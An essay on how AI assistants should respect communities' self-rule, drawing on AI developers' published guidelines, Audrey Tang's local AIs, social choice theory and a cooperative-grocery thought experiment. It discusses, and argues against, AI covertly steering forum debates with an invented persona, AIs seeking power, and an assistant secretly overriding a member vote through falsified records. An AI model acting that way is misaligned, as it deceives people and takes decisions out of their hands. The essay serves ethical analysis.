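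They come closer to protecting groups when they discuss influence on opinion. Claude talks with so many people that nudging each of them towards its own views could make a whole society think more alike. They want Claude to avoid this, both out of respect for individual users and to maintain healthy "group epistemics", their term for how people work out together what is true. By that standard, covertly steering thousands of arguments on a forum would harm the discussion as well as each person in it.

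OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Two of the Spec's five values are relevant to communities. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model that respects human agency should leave people better able to understand their situation and make their own choices. A model that acts with care takes account of everyone affected and follows relevant social and professional norms.

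Agency in this sense belongs primarily to individuals. The guidance on norms could apply better to groups, since a forum's ban on bots is plausibly a relevant social norm. But a model could follow this guidance by giving weight to the ban simply because ignoring it upsets people, without treating the forum as entitled to decide anything.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that gives a stronger reason for restraint. According to the passage, people lose some of their agency when a model decides for itself what they want deep down, or "what future society should choose", because its judgement replaces theirs. The model should instead point out what people may have overlooked and help them reflect, without treating what it predicts they will decide as something they have already decided. This objection doesn't assume that the model's judgement is worse than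 theirs, so it would apply to Martin too. The passage also mentions a choice that belongs to a society and not just to one person.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also gave institutions some protection. Its red lines, which are based on the importance of human safety and human rights, forbade using the models to erode participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz reports that these red lines have not changed.

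Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the other rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. According to Mowshowitz, users can now override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects. That could matter to communities, because damage to a forum is often a side effect of something a user wants for other reasons.

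Both companies also leave communities out of the list of who may instruct a model. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build products on it, and users. OpenAI's models take theirs from OpenAI, developers and users. A forum that has not set up the model itself is a third party. The model should consider the forum's interests, but the forum's rules do not count as instructions. In the Zurich case, the researchers were the users and the forum was the third party. The forum's third-party status is an inference from how the documents assign authority, and neither company states it as an aim.

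OpenAI has argued that people and institutions need clear expectations of how AI systems should behave, and published rules can help a community decide whether to allow a model. The company is also asking the public where they disagree with its new Model Spec. But OpenAI still decides what to do with the answers, so a community that objects has been consulted but has not taken part in the decision.

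### Giving each community its own AI

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, wants communities to have much more control than this. Tang imagines many AI systems, each looking after one community or place, such as a city or a river. Tang calls them "kami", after the local spirits of Japanese tradition. The river's kami has no authority over the forest, and its budget and speed are limited. Where the concerns of different kami overlap, Tang applies the principle of subsidiarity, under which people should settle a problem at the most local level that can deal with it.

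In one of Tang's examples, a city sets up a chatbot after a flood to help people apply for emergency cash. People describe what they need in their own language. The organisers keep disagreements visible, for instance between renters and homeowners, who can't prove their losses in the same way. Everyone who contributes can see how the city used their words and object that they meant something else. Communities would also write the rules for their AI in plain language and change them whenever they liked.

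Tang defends this arrangement partly for its results, since local people know their own circumstances and a system with narrow limits has less opportunity to seize power. But Tang also thinks that the relationships within a community are the purpose of its AI, not just a means of solving problems efficiently. That fits the argument from shared aims quite well. If the people of a flooded town want to look after one another, a system that puts neighbours in touch serves that aim in a way that even a perfectly efficient payment system would not.

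Some AI safety researchers doubt that such an arrangement would last. An AI that accepts limits may lose out to one that gathers as much money and influence as it can, just as the most ambitious people often end up with the most power. Tang replies that we should make defence easier than attack, so that cooperative systems can protect themselves. This may be possible, but it depends on future technology. If it fails, somebody else's AI could settle a community's affairs even when the community's own AI is well behaved.

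Another criticism is that an AI might keep a community so faithful to its present values that nobody ever seriously considers changing them. Tang answers that the community can rewrite the rules at any time. That helps, but this power is worth less if the AI chooses what people hear when they discuss changing the rules. The condition that joint authors' intentions must be authentic gives a community a reason to keep some of its discussions free of its AI, even if the AI behaves well.

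### Control through social choice

Subsidiarity concerns the level at which people should decide, not how to combine the views of people who disagree. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to find places where people could control an AI system together. These include the choice of training data, the goals the system is trained to pursue, and the values it should follow. The earliest decision is whether to use an AI for a given purpose at all, and a forum that bans bots has decided not to. People could also agree to a system only if it passes certain tests, such as showing little bias when it sorts job applications.

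Their model treats a finished AI system as a function:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

X is the request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the system's answer. In one of their examples, a pupil asks a chatbot what she could study at university if she likes video games. The stakeholders are the education authorities, parents' associations and universities, and each has views about what the chatbot should tell her. With the request held fixed, the system does the same thing as a voting rule, which picks one outcome in response to many people's preferences. We can therefore judge it by the standards that theorists use for voting rules:

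- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which stakeholder holds which preferences.
- **Participation.** Nobody gets a worse answer, by her own lights, because she stated her preferences.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one possible answer to another, the system does not give the other.
- **Pareto efficiency.** The system does not give an answer if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

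Real systems are too complex and unpredictable to meet such standards every time, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often they fail. One practical test compares the system's answer with the one it gives when it ignores the stakeholders. Something has gone wrong if all the stakeholders would have preferred the second answer.

These standards are better at measuring whether people get what they want than whether they decide anything. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everybody equally. Such a system also satisfies participation, because stating a preference can't make anyone worse off if it makes no difference. If the system ignored everyone but guessed their preferences perfectly, it would also satisfy unanimity and Pareto efficiency. We can infer from Lovett and Zuehl's theory that people would no more jointly author this system's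 answers than they would the decisions of a foreign governor who finds out what they want and does it. Bachmann and colleagues deny that democracy is only adding up preferences, and they expect stakeholders to need councils and debates to form their views.

Making decisions fair over time could do more to give members authorship of how their community's AI behaves. If a group makes up a fifth of the stakeholders, a proportional rule would let it influence at least a fifth of the decisions. A minority that would lose every majority vote would then sometimes win, and would become an author of part of what the AI does.

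The proposal also raises the problem of who should decide. Bachmann and colleagues use "stakeholders" to mean everyone the system affects, often including the public at large. The tennis club's neighbours would then have a say in the club's AI, and people in Ontario would have a say in Quebec's. This makes sense for a system that sorts job applications across a country, but for a community's own affairs it goes against subsidiarity, because it gives outsiders a vote on matters that self-determination is supposed to leave to members.

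The company that builds the system is not a stakeholder in the model, because it chooses the function. The stakeholders therefore have only as much control as the company allows. If the company followed their preferences when it liked them but would otherwise have replaced the system, they would be like the voters whose neighbour planned a coup in case they elected the Communists.

### A floor that no community can lower

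Giving communities control of their AI looks less attractive when a community runs on bribery. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should not train AI to share whatever values people have, because those values often lead to failed states, corruption and misery. They want every AI to be competent while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful. If it meets these requirements, it can adapt to local language and conventions, and to the many trade-offs between values on which communities may legitimately differ.

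Competence is the goal, and the other three are constraints on how the AI may pursue it. An assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not include a made-up customer testimonial. If it can't help without breaking a constraint, it can decline. Kazeev and Phan stress that honesty has to be a constraint and not just one good thing among others. An AI that cared only about outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it.

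This would have ruled out the invented survivor on r/changemyview, even if the forum had welcomed such characters. But it might have allowed labelled AI comments on a forum that bans AI. Kazeev and Phan's standard of lawfulness concerns bribery, fraud and the evasion of justice, and a forum's rules are not laws. Their floor therefore protects people from deception better than it protects groups from being overruled. An AI might still follow the ban as a local convention, but the floor would not require it.

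A floor is compatible with most theories of self-determination. Stilz requires minimal justice, and Altman and Wellman require a state to protect human rights. The harder disagreement is about who sets the floor. Kazeev and Phan want to tie it to external measures, such as whether an AI's forecasts come true and whether officials apply rules impartially, rather than to people's approval. They also worry that letting people whose values violate the floor negotiate the standards might amount to endorsing those values. But even if the developers get the floor right, they are outsiders to most of the communities that use their models, and being right may not entitle them to set the floor, just as it did not entitle Martin to run the tennis club.

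A floor mostly limits what the AI will do, whereas Martin wanted to control what the members did. A printer who refuses to print a club's libellous newsletter has not taken over the club, because the members can still print it themselves. An AI that won't help a town council hide a bribe leaves the council where it would have been without AI. This argument is weaker the more a community depends on one supplier. If a single company's models wrote all of a town's letters and kept all its accounts, their refusals would work almost like vetoes. Even then, a floor of a few widely shared constraints would do little damage, but a long list of the developer's opinions could do a great deal.

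Kazeev and Phan's idea of competence has a different difficulty. They leave the choice of goals to users and let communities disagree about them, but people often care about doing a thing themselves as well as getting it done. An AI that took "keep the shop running well" as a complete description of what a shop's owners wanted could be perfectly competent and still take away what they valued most, the chance to run it themselves.

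### A cooperative's Saturdays

Fifty-three households own a village grocery as a cooperative. They vote, 31 to 22, to staff it themselves on Saturdays instead of hiring two trained workers. Hannah, who keeps the accounts, voted against the plan. She believes, correctly, that trained workers would serve customers faster and waste less food, and that these gains would outweigh their wages. The cooperative uses an AI assistant to arrange shifts and pay bills. Hannah asks it to book agency staff for every Saturday, pay them out of the repairs budget, and record the members' shifts as "covered".

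This request is easy to refuse. Carrying it out would deceive the other members and misuse their money, so it falls below Kazeev and Phan's floor. It also fails the tests Askell and Carlsmith suggest for a legitimate use of power: whether the process is fair, whether anyone can hold the person to account, and whether she acts openly.

Suppose instead that Hannah tells everyone what she is going to do and pays the workers herself, and the system lets her make bookings without anyone's approval. On Saturday morning the members arrive for their shift and find two capable strangers behind the counter. Without the deception, theories of self-rule give the assistant different reasons for refusing. The table also covers David, a member who can't work on Saturdays because he keeps the Jewish Sabbath. Under the new rule, the cooperative will expel anyone who misses three shifts. Everything in the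 table is inferred from the theories rather than stated by their defenders.

| View | Hannah's request | Helping the members decide | Protecting David |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental** | Refuse only if respecting votes gives better results | Do whatever leads to the best decision | Seek an exemption if it does more good than harm |
| **Joint authorship** | Refuse even though Hannah is right | Inform members and help them coordinate, but leave the choice to them | Help him persuade the others; his claim to stay needs another basis |
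| **Corporate** | Follow the vote until the cooperative changes it | Keep the cooperative's decisions consistent | Rely on its rules and on the rights it must respect |

On the instrumental view, the assistant can still have good reasons to refuse. It has the accounts but may lack the information that Saturday shifts are the only time some members see one another. Askell and Carlsmith similarly note that Claude often lacks context and can repeat the same mistake across many conversations. An assistant that overruled votes in a thousand cooperatives whenever its estimates favoured doing so could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed an error. But these reasons depend on how often the assistant is wrong. If it had a long and excellent record, an instrumentalist should eventually tell it to book the staff.

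On the joint-authorship view, a better record makes no difference to what the members lose. They meant to run the shop together on Saturdays, and the strangers behind the counter have stopped them. Some of the 22 who voted against the plan may have lost something too, if they wanted the members to settle such matters by vote. Because Hannah is a member, the cooperative may still count as self-determining in the sense that no outsider has decided for it. But its members have lost their joint authorship, because one of them used a machine to decide for the rest.

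A defender of the corporate view would say that the assistant works for the cooperative, and the cooperative has decided. This gives the same answer for a different reason, and the difference shows if the members change their minds. Suppose that by spring all 53 households privately hate the Saturday shifts, but each assumes that the others enjoy them. On the corporate view, the decision stands until a meeting reverses it. On the joint-authorship view, there is hardly any shared intention left to protect. Even so, the assistant should not cancel the shifts itself, because it would be acting on its guess about what the members would decide. It could suggest a meeting instead. An instrumentalist might see no need for one if the assistant was sure of the result.

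It also matters whose assistant Hannah is using. If the cooperative set it up, Askell and Carlsmith would treat the cooperative as the business deploying the model and Hannah as a user, and the model could treat the vote as part of its instructions. If Hannah uses her own assistant at home, the cooperative is a third party, and the assistant is under no instruction to follow its vote. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to respect a user's decisions about "things within their own life and purview", but what the shop does on Saturdays isn't hers alone to decide. That gives her own assistant a reason to hesitate, though a weaker one than a direct instruction would. On the joint-authorship view, this difference should matter much less than under the developers' rules, because the members lose their Saturdays whichever assistant she uses.

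### Helping people decide

An assistant would be of little use to the cooperative if it only refused to interfere. It could also prepare the figures for the next meeting, explain what each option would cost, and find out what the members disagree about. All three views support this kind of help but disagree about how far it should go.

If only the quality of the decision matters, the assistant should recommend hiring staff and argue for it as persuasively as it honestly can. Results on r/changemyview suggest it might do this very well. If the members' joint authorship matters, persuading them is less clearly a success, because their vote may reflect the adviser's views more than their own. In that case, the assistant would do better to present the best arguments for each side and say clearly what it doesn't know, which is roughly what Askell and Carlsmith ask of Claude on political questions.

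An AI assistant could also help members coordinate on an alternative, which the labourers who built the pyramids could not do. If 40 households would happily work on Sundays but each thinks it is the only one, an assistant that asks everyone and reports the answers gives them a new option. This adds to their self-rule, provided they then choose for themselves. The assistant adds much less if it drafts the new rule, predicts that the rule will pass, and sends it to 53 people who approve it without reading it.

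The corporate view gives most weight to keeping the cooperative's decisions consistent. Members might vote in May to staff the shop themselves, in June to open until ten at night, and in July to limit everyone to one shift a month. The assistant can point out that they can't do all three, which would be useful on any of the views. But if the assistant resolved the conflict itself, for example by quietly dropping the late opening, it would have made a decision that the members hadn't voted on.

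### The member who cannot work on Saturdays

David's case is a small-scale example of the problem of the internal minority. None of the three views fully explains why the cooperative should not expel him. An instrumentalist will usually favour an exemption, since letting him work on Sundays burdens the others very little, but would have to reconsider if enough members resented it. On the joint-authorship view, David is not an author of the rule, and expelling him might even increase the others' authorship, as driving Ruth out of the tennis club might. Lovett and Zuehl would therefore have to appeal to equality instead. On the corporate view, the right to decide belongs to the cooperative, and David needs a right of his own to set against it.

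The assistant can do a good deal for David without taking the decision away from the members. It can tell him how to appeal, help him write a motion for the next meeting, and tell the organisers that the rule excludes people who keep the Sabbath, which they may not have thought of. It should also tell them if the rule might break the law on religious discrimination. This help gives David a better chance of sharing in the decision.

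Secretly recording David as present every Saturday would be kinder than what Hannah wanted, but it would deceive the members and cancel part of their vote in the same way. If the meeting rejects his motion, the assistant could still decline to write the letter expelling him. The members would then have to write it themselves, and David could take it to court.
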